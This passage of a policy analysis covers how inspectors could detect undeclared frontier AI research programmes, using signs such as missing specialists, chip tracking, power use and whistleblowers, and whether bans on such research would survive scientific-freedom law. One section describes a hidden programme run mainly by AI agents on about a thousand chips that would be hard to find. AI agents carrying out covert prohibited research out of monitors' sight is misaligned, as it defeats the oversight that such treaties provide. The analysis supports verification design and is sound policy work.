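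The same powers could also help a government control its own scientists. *Article IX* lets inspectors monitor the employment and whereabouts of people who used to do restricted research, or who now work in neighbouring fields. Scher warns that, without adequate safeguards, some mechanisms could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He prefers automated checks that protect privacy by default and involve a person only when something looks wrong. That would reduce casual snooping, but somebody would still decide what the system flags. Under *Article IX*, a domestic agency keeps in contact with researchers and imposes the penalties. Foreign inspectors would be looking for research that went unpunished, so they might not notice if the agency used a false accusation to silence a critic.

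## Finding a research programme that a state has not declared

Auditors and code reviews work only in laboratories that inspectors know about. A government that meant to cheat would do the work elsewhere, or quietly let a company or university do it. Inspectors would have to infer that the programme exists from the resources it needs, mainly people, money, chips and electricity, or find someone willing to talk about it.

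### Signs of a national programme

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that intelligence services watch for changes in AI researchers' behaviour, unexplained new buildings, and companies that look like fronts. Scher adds financial records, which might show who is renting chips or hiring. Nobody has measured how early such signs would appear, so the timings in the table are inferences from the order in which a project needs resources.

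| Sign | What it may reveal | How early | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists leave their jobs or drop out of sight | Who is on the team, and perhaps its subject | Around the start of work | The ban itself put them out of work; illness; lawful defence work |
| Publications suddenly stop | Which subject has become sensitive | Months or years after the start | Trade secrecy; obedience to the ban |
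| Hiring and security clearances | The team's size and a government's involvement | Months before the start | Cyber defence, weapons work, or staffing the treaty's own agency |
| Unexplained budgets | The programme's rough size | Before or during the work | Any other secret government activity |
| Chip purchases and rentals | How many experiments the team could run | Before the experiments | Commercial demand; smuggling for resale |
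| Data-centre power and cooling | The place and size of a large cluster | During construction | Cryptocurrency mining, cold stores, ordinary data centres |
| Unusual secrecy, such as guards or front companies | That somebody is hiding something | From the start | Tax evasion, trade secrets, military work |
| Models better than declared methods explain | That an unknown method probably exists | After it works | Better data, better scaffolding, practice on the test |

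Security clearance checks may give the earliest warning of an undeclared programme. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that the standard American background check can take months or even years, so a government that wants a vetted team has to start the checks well before the research. But defence ministries also recruit AI specialists for work the treaty allows, and the paperwork for those recruits would look much the same.

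An unexpectedly good model is stronger evidence of an undeclared programme, but it appears only after the research has succeeded and others can copy the method. If a government kept the model for its own agencies, outsiders might never see it.

### The missing fission papers

The best-known inference from a gap in the scientific literature comes from the Second World War. In 1940 two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without a neutron hitting them. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant near Voronezh, went to the university library there to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that leading American and British physicists who had published on fission in 1939 had stopped writing about it. He concluded that their governments were working on an atomic bomb, and in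 April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet bomb programme.

Flyorov was right, and he noticed the gap in the journals before the US Army set up the Manhattan Project in the summer of 1942. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on fission. His letter was probably not decisive, because Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports of the British bomb project since the previous autumn. The gap also gave him no information about how to build a bomb. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies later passed on information about the design of the plutonium bomb and the enrichment of uranium.

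The inference worked because fission had been an open field. Its physicists competed to publish first and few had a commercial reason to keep quiet, so government secrecy was by far the best explanation for the gap. AI companies do have commercial reasons to withhold research. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report gave no details of the model's size, hardware or training method, citing both competition and safety. It would have been wrong to infer a secret state programme from that omission, and the same reasoning would have cast suspicion on most other leading laboratories.

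A ban would make missing publications an even weaker sign of secret research, because papers on the prohibited topics would disappear from states that complied as well as those that cheated. Inspectors might learn more from gaps in lawful work. If ten specialists at an institute officially moved to weather forecasting and only seven ever published on it, inspectors could ask what the other three were doing. But a careful government would avoid such a gap by listing all ten as authors on routine forecasting papers.

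Reading published papers should still catch researchers who don't hide their work. Scher expects that some might keep publishing forbidden research for ideological reasons, and notes that the IAEA already collects scientific papers as part of its safeguards.

### How many people inspectors would have to watch

Watching individual researchers is practical only if there are few of them. A footnote to the book's treaty, on the If Anyone Builds It website, cites a 2025 interview with David Luan, head of Amazon's artificial general intelligence lab. Luan said there were fewer than 150 people he would give a huge computing budget to build a frontier model. Scher, using estimates from the draft agreement, gives a range from thousands, for the technical staff of frontier companies, to tens of millions, if all software engineers and everyone employed by AI chip companies are included. He considers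 tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

The estimates differ mostly because they assume different skills. Luan was estimating how many people could lead an enormously expensive training run, which a hidden research team may never attempt. The team needs people who can think of a better method and test it on a few chips. Kingma and Ba were doctoral students when they introduced the Adam optimiser, and a list of the 150 most trusted names in the field would probably have left them out. But the tens of millions include many people who would need years of training before they could do this work.

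A researcher's disappearance from public view is stronger evidence of a secret programme when the list of researchers being tracked is short. Suppose 2% of researchers drop out of public view each year for ordinary reasons. On a list of 150, that is three people, and an intelligence service could look into each of them. On a list of 30,000, it is 600, and a secret team of ten would be hard to pick out among them.

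Criminal penalties would reduce the number of people willing to do the work. Scher informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. In a field of 30,000 researchers, that would leave the equivalent of 300 to 3,000, still far more than a small programme needs.

### Following the chips

Chips and the buildings that house them are the only inputs to AI research with a noticeable physical footprint. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a data centre must be to stay hidden from outsiders.

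A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a site looks unusual in satellite images. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside.

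One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their boundary of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The boundary also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think one cannot rule out hidden clusters of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one near the upper end would be difficult to hide.

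Electricity records are also less useful for finding small facilities than large ones. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to check if the power companies cooperated. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 100 kilowatts. Sixteen H100s need about 16 kilowatts, less than some public car chargers.

Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track the chips themselves, because only a few companies can make them and it may become possible to train a model across scattered sites. If every new chip goes straight to a monitored site, inspectors only need to search for the chips that existed before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted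 for.

Sales records help least where buyers already have reasons to hide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power and would fill more than 41,000 clusters of sixteen chips. The US think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips in a quick search of three Chinese online marketplaces. Most buyers of smuggled chips probably wanted them for ordinary commercial computing, so a missing chip is only weak evidence of secret research.

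### Getting insiders to talk

A well-placed insider can reveal a research programme even if it shows no outward signs. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects, and a system for whistleblowing would be fairly easy to set up. He suggests secure and anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum that extends to the whistleblower's family. He models the rewards on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

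The commission pays its informants out of fines, but a government that hides a laboratory won't pay a fine, so the treaty's members would have to change the model by putting up the money in advance. They would also have to pay only for reports that turn out to be true, to avoid rewarding rumours.

Money may not be an informant's main motive. Most of the early nuclear spies acted out of ideology, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986 for reasons of conscience. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. A safe way out of the country would matter more to someone in his position than a financial reward.

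The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know. If each of *n* insiders has an independent chance *p* of reporting the programme in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each insider independently has a 0.2% chance of exposing the programme in a given year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that at least one does so is 86% with a thousand insiders and 2% with ten. In a police state, insiders share the same fear, so their decisions are not independent, and the chance for the large programme could be much lower. Governments can also keep most staff from knowing what they are working on. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers, and most did not know they were helping to build a bomb.

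Inspectors could also interview researchers instead of waiting for them to come forward. The book's treaty would allow this. Scher suggests that the researcher's government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors, but a researcher is unlikely to reveal an undeclared programme in front of an official from that government. In early 2003, Iraqi scientists invited to private interviews with UN inspectors mostly insisted on having an official present.

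Scher would add lie detectors. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests of all their staff, but there is no good scientific evidence that the tests work as a screening tool. Scher thinks even an unreliable signal could prompt a closer look. He also proposes sting operations, in which an agent pretends to recruit for a secret project to see who accepts, or tries to rent chips for one.

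Leaders could help expose secret frontier research by announcing that it is a serious offence even when a superior orders it. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal charter. A similar order would be easy for a government to issue and its rivals could see it, but a government running a secret programme could issue one too.

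### Intelligence services and challenge inspections

International inspectors have long relied on national intelligence services. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA has often learned of violations from these services rather than through its own work. In September 2007, for example, Israel bombed an undeclared reactor it had discovered in Syria. The IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

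States would probably not let an international body do its own spying, because that would put their secrets at new risk. A treaty can instead protect the spying that governments already do. The American–Soviet and American–Russian arms agreements from SALT I to New START allowed each side to monitor the other by its own technical means and forbade interference with that monitoring. But satellites reveal little about algorithmic research, and intercepted messages may become harder to trust. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that AI will flood the world with disinformation and may undermine secure electronic communications, which would make human sources more important.

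A government that suspects a particular building needs a way to get inside. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any party demand a challenge inspection at any site in another party's territory. The inspected state gets as little as twelve hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival. It cannot refuse the inspection, but it may cover equipment unrelated to the accusation. The convention's Executive Council can stop an abusive request by a three-quarters majority.

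No state has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, Britain publicly accused Russia of having developed the poison, but it asked the convention's inspectors to identify the substance and did not request a challenge inspection in Russia. A state might hold back because it could have to disclose its sources, because the accused would claim to have been cleared if inspectors found nothing, or because the accused could respond with a challenge of its own. The right may have deterred some cheating anyway, but there is no way to measure that.

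These worries could be worse in an agreement between Washington and Beijing. In a dataset of treaties, Uppsala University (2026) found that the parties inspect each other directly under 95% of bilateral treaties, while nearly half of multilateral treaties use an institution's inspectors. Without such an institution, every challenge would be one rival accusing the other. Scher suggests having an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve the warrants. That would make a request look less hostile, though a host that disliked the judge could withhold consent.

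Twelve hours is also long enough to move sixteen chips off the site in a van. Inspectors would be more likely to find notes and experiment logs, since researchers need to record what they have tried, but researchers can encrypt or delete those files. The right to inspect is most useful for a large site that the owner can't empty overnight.

### What the published estimates measure

A negotiator would want to know how likely a secret programme is to be discovered. For nuclear weapons, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models covert programmes using assumptions chosen to match IAEA assessments of about a 90% chance of detection. Nuclear programmes need special materials and large plants, so this figure is of little use for estimating the chance of detecting AI research.

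Verification has a mixed record even for nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds no known major failure in the systems that checked the main American–Russian missile treaties and the test ban. But the IAEA's older safeguards, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. All the weapons programmes at those sites were discovered or ended before they had produced a bomb. A secret AI programme would leave less time for discovery, because it has no equivalent of the years a state spends making bomb material.

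Most published estimates for AI are about chips. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released a scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the scenario, reports that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

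The 98.5% is an estimate of the share of chips that governments would find, not of the chance that they would find a programme. It is also much higher than the 78% that Koopmanschap and Barten's figures give for chips with a publicly known owner, though governments could demand customer records that outsiders can't see. If governments missed 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips, that would leave about 300,000, enough for nearly 19,000 clusters of sixteen. The estimate of a decade is for a scenario in which regulated AI keeps advancing on far more chips than the cheat has. A hidden programme would have less to catch up with if everybody else had stopped.

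It is useful to consider how large an undeclared stockpile or production effort could be without being detected, as the US National Academies did for nuclear materials in a 2005 study. By Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, at least several thousand AI chips could go undetected. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed fewer than eight chips, so a research programme could be far below the limit of detection and still be worth running.

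### Combining weak signs

An analyst will rarely have proof, and has to decide how much a sign should change an earlier estimate. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

*odds after the sign* = *odds before* × *likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the sign if there is a hidden programme, divided by its probability if there isn't. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% probability that a certain state has a hidden programme, which is odds of 1 to 19. Several optimiser specialists then disappear from public view, which the analyst judges three times as likely if the programme exists. The odds become 3 to 19, or about 14%. Satellite images then show an unexplained building with heavy cooling, which the analyst judges ten times as likely if the programme exists. If the two signs are independent, the odds become 30 to 19, or about 61%.

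If a state starts with a 5% chance of having a secret programme, the two signs together would raise that to 61%. That might justify requesting an inspection but hardly sanctions, since there would still be a 39% chance that the state was innocent. The result also depends on the starting figure. The nuclear model assumes that each of ten states has a 0.5% chance of beginning a secret programme in any year, and from that starting figure the same two signs would lead to only 13%.

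The signs may well have a common innocent cause. For example, a lawful military project could hire the specialists and construct the building. Suppose the specialists disappear in 60% of states with a hidden programme and 20% of states without one, and the building appears in 50% and 5%, which gives the ratios of three and ten. If the signs are independent, both occur in 30% of states with a hidden programme and 1% of states without one, so the combined ratio is 30. But if every state that has such a building and no hidden programme also hired the specialists for it, both signs occur in 5% of states without a hidden programme. The combined ratio then falls to 6, and the probability of a hidden programme is 24% instead of 61%.

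Intelligence reports can overlap in the same way. Before the 2003 invasion, the American claim that Iraq had mobile germ-weapons laboratories rested largely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had made the story up. If two agencies repeat one source, an analyst should count the report once. Analysts who watch many signs will also see some by chance. If each of the eight signs in the table independently had a 10% chance of appearing for innocent reasons in a given year, an honest state would show at least one in 57% of years.

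### Three hidden programmes

The table compares three invented programmes, again assuming that each insider has a 0.2% chance of reporting the work in a year.

| | Large state project | Small team | Programme run mainly by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who know | 2,000 | 6 | 6 |
| H100-equivalents | 20,000 | 16 | 1,000 |
| Power for the chips | 20 megawatts | 16 kilowatts | 1 megawatt |
| Chance that somebody reports it in a year | 98% | 1% | 1% |
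| Most useful clue | Whistleblowers, clearances and cooling equipment | A personal contact, or later use of the method on a monitored cluster | Missing chips, or a stolen model |

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that another state is running a large secret project. If a search with a 90% chance of finding the project finds nothing, that estimate should fall to about 0.5%. If the government instead suspects a team of six people with sixteen chips, and its search has only a 2% chance of finding them, finding nothing should lower the estimate only from 5% to 4.9%. Governments could therefore reassure each other fairly well that neither was running a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but years of unsuccessful searches would give them almost no evidence about whether such a small team existed.

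A small team doing undeclared research might not belong to the state. If a government chose not to investigate a university group, it would have no budget or clearances to conceal and could plausibly say it knew nothing about the work. The group would make progress slowly, but it could pass a finished method to the government in an afternoon.

A programme run mainly by AI systems needs more chips than the small team, because both the agents and the experiments run on them. But it has few people whom inspectors could watch or who might defect, and nobody has to leave a job or apply for a clearance to join it. Its operators would need a model good enough at research, which they might download, steal or already own. The agents would produce very complete records of what they had tried, so an intelligence service that broke into the cluster could learn more than it would from any single scientist.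 The cluster would be hard to find, though, because a thousand chips can run in a building that looks like a supermarket from above.

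## Keeping restrictions within the law on scientific freedom

A search for hidden programmes would mostly affect researchers who have done nothing wrong, and in many countries the law protects their work. Developing a new training method usually involves four activities that a state could restrict: small experiments, tests on a large cluster, publication, and teaching or discussion. A government can regulate the cluster for ordinary safety reasons, as it does a chemical plant, but in a democracy it needs a far stronger reason to restrict publication, teaching or discussion. Small experiments fall in between, and courts have addressed them least.

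Article VIII of Scher and colleagues' draft covers all four activities once officials have classified the research as prohibited.

### The human right to do research

Article 15(3) of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) obliges governments to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". Kinzelbach (2024), in *The origin and contested meaning of freedom*, counts 171 ratifications among the UN's 193 members. China and the United States would lead the draft agreement, but the covenant binds only China, which ratified it in 2001. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it.

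The article grew out of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which delegates negotiated in 1948 with the atomic bomb and Nazi medical experiments in mind. The Soviet Union proposed that the declaration should direct science towards progress, peace and democracy. Eleanor Roosevelt, for the United States, refused to place science "at the service of politics", and Kinzelbach reports that delegates defeated the proposal by 25 votes to 10. Opponents of an AI research ban could cite that vote, but the delegates rejected a goal that all science would have to serve, which is different from forbidding one dangerous line of work.

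Article 4 of the covenant allows a state to restrict the right only by law, only in ways compatible with the nature of the right, and only to promote "the general welfare in a democratic society". The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020) explains how to apply these conditions. The committee consists of independent experts who monitor compliance with the covenant, and its comments are influential but not binding.

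Lawyers usually apply four tests to a restriction. Legality requires a law that sets out the restriction clearly enough for people to know in advance what they may do. A legitimate aim, under this covenant, means the general welfare. National security is not a separate ground, although it is one in the UN's companion covenant on civil and political rights, which protects free expression. Necessity requires the state to choose the measure that restricts rights least among those that could reasonably achieve the aim. Proportionality requires that the burden not outweigh the benefit.

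The UN Committee accepts that states may have to restrict how scientists work, for example to protect people who take part in experiments. But a state that restricts the content of research carries a "strict burden of justification". A ban on better optimisers would restrict content, because it limits what researchers may find out, whereas a limit on computing would mainly restrict how they work. The Committee also says that scientists have, in principle, a right to publish their results, and that any restriction on that right must also comply with Article 4.

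Supporters of a ban could appeal to the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against serious and irreversible threats to human life before scientists are certain of them. The committee endorses the principle but says that applying it to research itself is controversial. It also wants the public to hear about the risks and help decide whether they are acceptable. That would be difficult if the evidence of danger were a secret training method.

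The committee also discusses international drug treaties, which impede research on some substances by classing them as harmful and medically worthless. Some of these classifications lacked adequate scientific support, and there is now credible evidence that cannabis helps with certain epilepsies. The committee therefore asks states to review their policies regularly. A category of AI research could also be forbidden without adequate evidence, and this mistake would be harder to correct because the experiments needed to show the research was harmless would themselves be illegal.

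UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018) asks governments to keep restrictions on publications "strictly minimized" and to give researchers a clear way to find out whether a restriction applies and to appeal. The recommendation is not binding, and its passage on publications mostly concerns employers. *Principiis obsta (et respice finem)!*, an article on the right to science, considers the recommendation an imperfect blueprint and argues for limited state intervention and more power for scientists themselves. An AI treaty could follow that advice by giving scientists seats on the body that classifies research, though many of them would have careers at stake.

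### European courts

Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires scientific research to be "free of constraint" and academic freedom to be respected. Article 52 allows restrictions that meet tests much like those in the UN covenant. The charter binds EU institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice found that Hungary had violated Article 13 by imposing conditions on foreign universities that Central European University in Budapest could not meet. A laboratory or university could therefore challenge an AI research ban as an institution, without waiting for an official to punish one of its scientists.

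Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, gives stronger protection on paper. Article 5(3) declares research and teaching free and contains no general permission to restrict them. Parliament can restrict them only to protect something else of constitutional rank, such as human life or health.

Germany's Constitutional Court applied this rule to genetic engineering in 2010. The state of Saxony-Anhalt had challenged federal rules on genetically modified crops, including a public register of fields and strict liability for contaminating a neighbour's harvest. The court upheld them, reasoning that lawmakers had a special duty of care because scientists had not yet settled the long-term effects. This is probably the best European precedent for restricting AI research before anyone can prove the danger. But the German rules still allowed the research, though they made it more expensive and more public,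 so a court would demand a stronger justification from a government that wanted to end a whole field of inquiry.

### American law on code

The US Constitution does not mention research, and the Supreme Court has never recognised a right to carry out experiments. Scientists who challenge a restriction usually rely on the First Amendment, which protects speech. The government can regulate conduct fairly easily, even if this incidentally limits speech. It has much more trouble defending a prior restraint, an order or licensing rule that blocks publication in advance.

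The closest cases concern encryption. Until late 1996 the United States classed most encryption software as a munition, so anyone who put it online might need an arms-export licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as source code, the human-readable form of a program. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint.

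A panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. By then the Commerce Department had taken over the rules, but officials still had almost unlimited discretion, some decisions had no deadline, and applicants could not get effective court review. The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could hear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, the larger group never heard the case, and a district judge dismissed it in 2003. Lawyers still quote the panel's reasoning, but courts don't have to follow it.

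Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed book chapter that contained code, but told him he would need a licence to export the same code in electronic form. A district judge sided with the government. In April 2000 the appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed the decision, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges added that because code makes computers do things, the government can regulate it more than it can an essay. They sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

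Junger's case is a useful starting point for researchers, but it did not establish a general right to publish code. Neither case is much help in deciding whether trained models are protected, because people don't read a model's parameters to exchange ideas. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

### Secrecy from birth

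Scher and colleagues cite nuclear secrecy as a precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, though officials could later release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies as soon as somebody has the idea, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government document.

The government tested this rule in 1979, after the journalist Howard Morland worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified sources and interviews. His magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to publish the result. In March, Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but wrongly allowing it might help bring about nuclear annihilation.

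A Wisconsin newspaper published similar information in September, the government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November. No higher court decided whether Warren was right or whether the government can own a secret that a private person worked out alone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the constitutional question is unresolved.

Warren's reasoning is close to theirs, since they also weigh a loss of freedom against the possible end of humanity. But he was ruling on a single article about an existing weapon, under a statute that specifically covered it. A government that wanted to stop a paper on optimisers would have to persuade a judge that the paper would bring the world appreciably closer to a machine nobody has built. The case also weakens the argument for secrecy, because others besides Morland could work out the principle from public sources.

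The more modest Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets federal agencies forbid people to disclose inventions for which they have applied for patents. Scher and colleagues note that agencies have issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography. The inventor can claim compensation, a provision an AI treaty might copy. But a company can avoid the act by keeping its training method a trade secret, and most academics publish methods without trying to patent them. Agencies also sometimes back down. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, but revoked it within months, after he and his university protested.

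American policy usually keeps university research open. Under National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), signed by President Reagan in 1985, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires secrecy, the government is supposed to classify the work instead of imposing informal limits. Export rules contain similar exemptions. American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, but a professor can generally teach published science to a foreign student without a licence.

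NSDD-189 would be a political obstacle to a research ban but only a weak legal one. A president can replace it, and it allows restrictions that Congress has put into law. It also excludes proprietary research, which probably includes most unpublished work at the leading AI companies.

A treaty restricting algorithmic research would still be subject to the First Amendment. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the US Supreme Court held that an international agreement cannot give the government powers that the Constitution denies it.

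### China

Article 47 of China's constitution gives citizens the freedom to do scientific research and commits the state to support creative work that benefits the people. Article 51 says that citizens may not use their freedoms to harm the interests of the state, society or the collective. The main statute, the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, as revised in 2021, also protects scientists' freedom to explore, but it places their work under the leadership of the Communist Party and prohibits research that endangers national security, the public interest or human health.

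China also has review procedures that an AI agreement could use. Ethics rules in force since December 2023 require institutions to obtain an additional expert review for listed kinds of high-risk research. The list includes highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that could endanger safety or health, and algorithms that can mobilise public opinion.

A Chinese scientist could not ask a court to strike down a research ban, because Chinese courts have no power to annul statutes. The constitution gives a committee of the national legislature the power to interpret it. China could therefore adopt a broad ban more easily than the United States could, and could reverse it or apply it selectively with less resistance. The UN covenant still binds China internationally, but the UN committee that monitors it can only criticise violations.

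This difference could cause trouble between the parties if an American court struck down the rule on publishing, because American scientists could then publish what Chinese scientists could not. Under international law, a government normally cannot cite its own constitution to excuse breaking a treaty, so the United States would have to either get the wording right before signing or negotiate an exception.

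### The draft's ban under the four tests

The burden on a democratic government depends heavily on which activity it wants to restrict.

| Activity | International and European law | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | A strict burden if the rule targets a subject; Germany requires a competing constitutional value | No settled right to experiment, but more doubtful if officials target an idea |
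| Use of large computers | Easier to justify as a safety rule if it applies whatever the subject | Probably lawful as regulation of conduct |
| Publication | A right in principle, subject to all four tests | Prior restraint, the hardest restriction to defend |
| Teaching and discussion | Protected as academic freedom and expression | Protected, unless the teacher knowingly helps with a crime or a banned group |

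Legality is the hardest requirement for Scher and colleagues' clause to meet. Researchers cannot easily tell whether their work would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence, and officials can change which research is restricted, on the same day in an emergency. The German constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them, and American courts strike down criminal laws whose meaning people have to guess. A law also has to define an offence more clearly when the penalty is heavier. The draft calls for penalties proportionate to the violation, but a footnote suggests that governments might consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity.

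A government could solve much of this by publishing each prohibited category a few weeks before enforcing it with criminal penalties. But a dangerous new method would stay legal during those weeks, and anyone who read the announcement would know where to look for it.

Preventing human extinction is a legitimate aim. But because only the United States and China would initially sit on the agreement's Executive Council, scientists elsewhere might suspect that the restrictions are meant to protect those two countries' lead, which is not a legitimate aim.

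The case for the broad ban is strongest on necessity. A government could argue in court that a rule confined to large clusters would miss the many AI innovations that need only a few chips, and that nobody can recall a method once it is published. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to want to obey the law, so a ban could prevent much research even if inspectors rarely caught anyone. Opponents would answer that a secret government team is the greater danger and the least likely to obey. That is a fair criticism of the policy, but courts do not usually strike down a law because some people will break it.

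The ban on teaching is much harder to defend. The draft does not make clear whether the ban covers methods that were public before the agreement, such as the Transformer. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights considered British orders that had stopped newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a former spy's memoirs. It accepted the orders while the material was secret, but found that they violated free expression once the book was on sale in the United States. A ban on lectures about published algorithms would be open to the same objection, because the information is already public. If the teaching ban covers only unpublished prohibited results, it adds fairly little to the ban on publishing them.

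Congress could probably enact a narrower ban on knowingly training members of a covert superintelligence project, though a ban on teaching an ordinary university course would be harder to justify. Federal law already forbids teaching someone to make a bomb if the teacher intends the knowledge to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the student does. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated foreign terrorist groups even in lawful skills, but it stressed that people remained free to speak independently.

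Proportionality depends on how seriously a court takes the danger. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and point out that governments impose strict safety rules for risks hundreds of times less likely. A judge who accepted that figure would probably find even a severe restriction justified. But the estimate comes from opinion surveys, and the legal question is how much of the risk the restriction removes. Restricting a single paper usually removes almost none, even if dozens of papers together would matter a great deal. American judges have required direct and immediate harm before they will stop a publication, a standard that a bomb design meets more easily than slow progress in training methods.

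Under current precedent, an American court would probably strike down the publishing and teaching bans as they apply to most papers and lectures. It is harder to predict how a court would rule on the ban on private experiments, but a government might well win if it could show that it was regulating dangerous work rather than suppressing an idea.

### A ban limited to large experiments

The agreement could instead forbid unapproved experiments that use more than sixteen H100-equivalents or a total of more than 10²² FLOP, and leave papers, lectures and smaller experiments alone. This would be far easier to defend in court because it restricts the use of equipment rather than the exchange of ideas, much as safety rules do in a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses. Researchers can also calculate whether they are over the limit, and most will never come near it.

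The narrow ban would not cover cheap discoveries such as the Transformer, whose inventors could have published their paper and lectured on it without permission. A government that wanted the broad ban would argue that the narrow one is not an alternative, because the law requires governments to choose the least restrictive measure only from those that can achieve the aim.

The approval process could also bring back some of the legal difficulty, depending on its details. A plain cap on computing applies to everyone, whatever they are studying. But if officials approve or refuse large experiments based on the method being tested, they are again judging the content of research and must meet the stricter burden. The approved-methods list has this problem, though the list is probably easier to justify for a run on hundreds of chips than for a student's project.

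A drafter could go somewhat further without restoring the whole ban. Officials might be able to block a particular paper for a limited time if they had to go to court promptly, prove the danger and compensate the author. American courts have long required deadlines and prompt judicial review when officials license films in advance, and the Bernstein panel criticised the encryption rules for lacking such safeguards. Few papers would meet the standard, and a judge might still refuse, but the government would have a lawful way to act against an exceptional discovery.

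### Lawful work that a vague ban deters

A vague rule can stop research before anyone enforces it. In 1977 a National Security Agency employee, apparently acting on his own initiative, wrote to an engineers' association to warn that publishing work on cryptography might break the arms-export rules. Three MIT researchers had just offered to mail their paper on RSA, a new encryption method that later helped secure internet commerce, to anyone who asked. Although no one had charged them, they held back thousands of copies for months while lawyers studied the question. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to private cryptographers' ideas.

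The AI drafts could have a similar effect on many more people. Article VIII of the book's treaty restricts improvements that make AI more efficient to use, so an engineer who wants to speed up a hospital's chatbot might reasonably consult a lawyer first. Scher and colleagues' narrower wording would worry fewer people, but an interpretability researcher would still be unsure whether a useful result was illegal. Doctoral students will probably choose another subject, since they can't pay for legal advice as large companies can.

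Scher and colleagues expect the restrictions to be somewhat broad within AI but hope they will do negligible damage outside it. They might not regret all of the resulting caution, since they want scientists to see dangerous research as unacceptable. A court would still weigh abandoned lawful projects against the ban.

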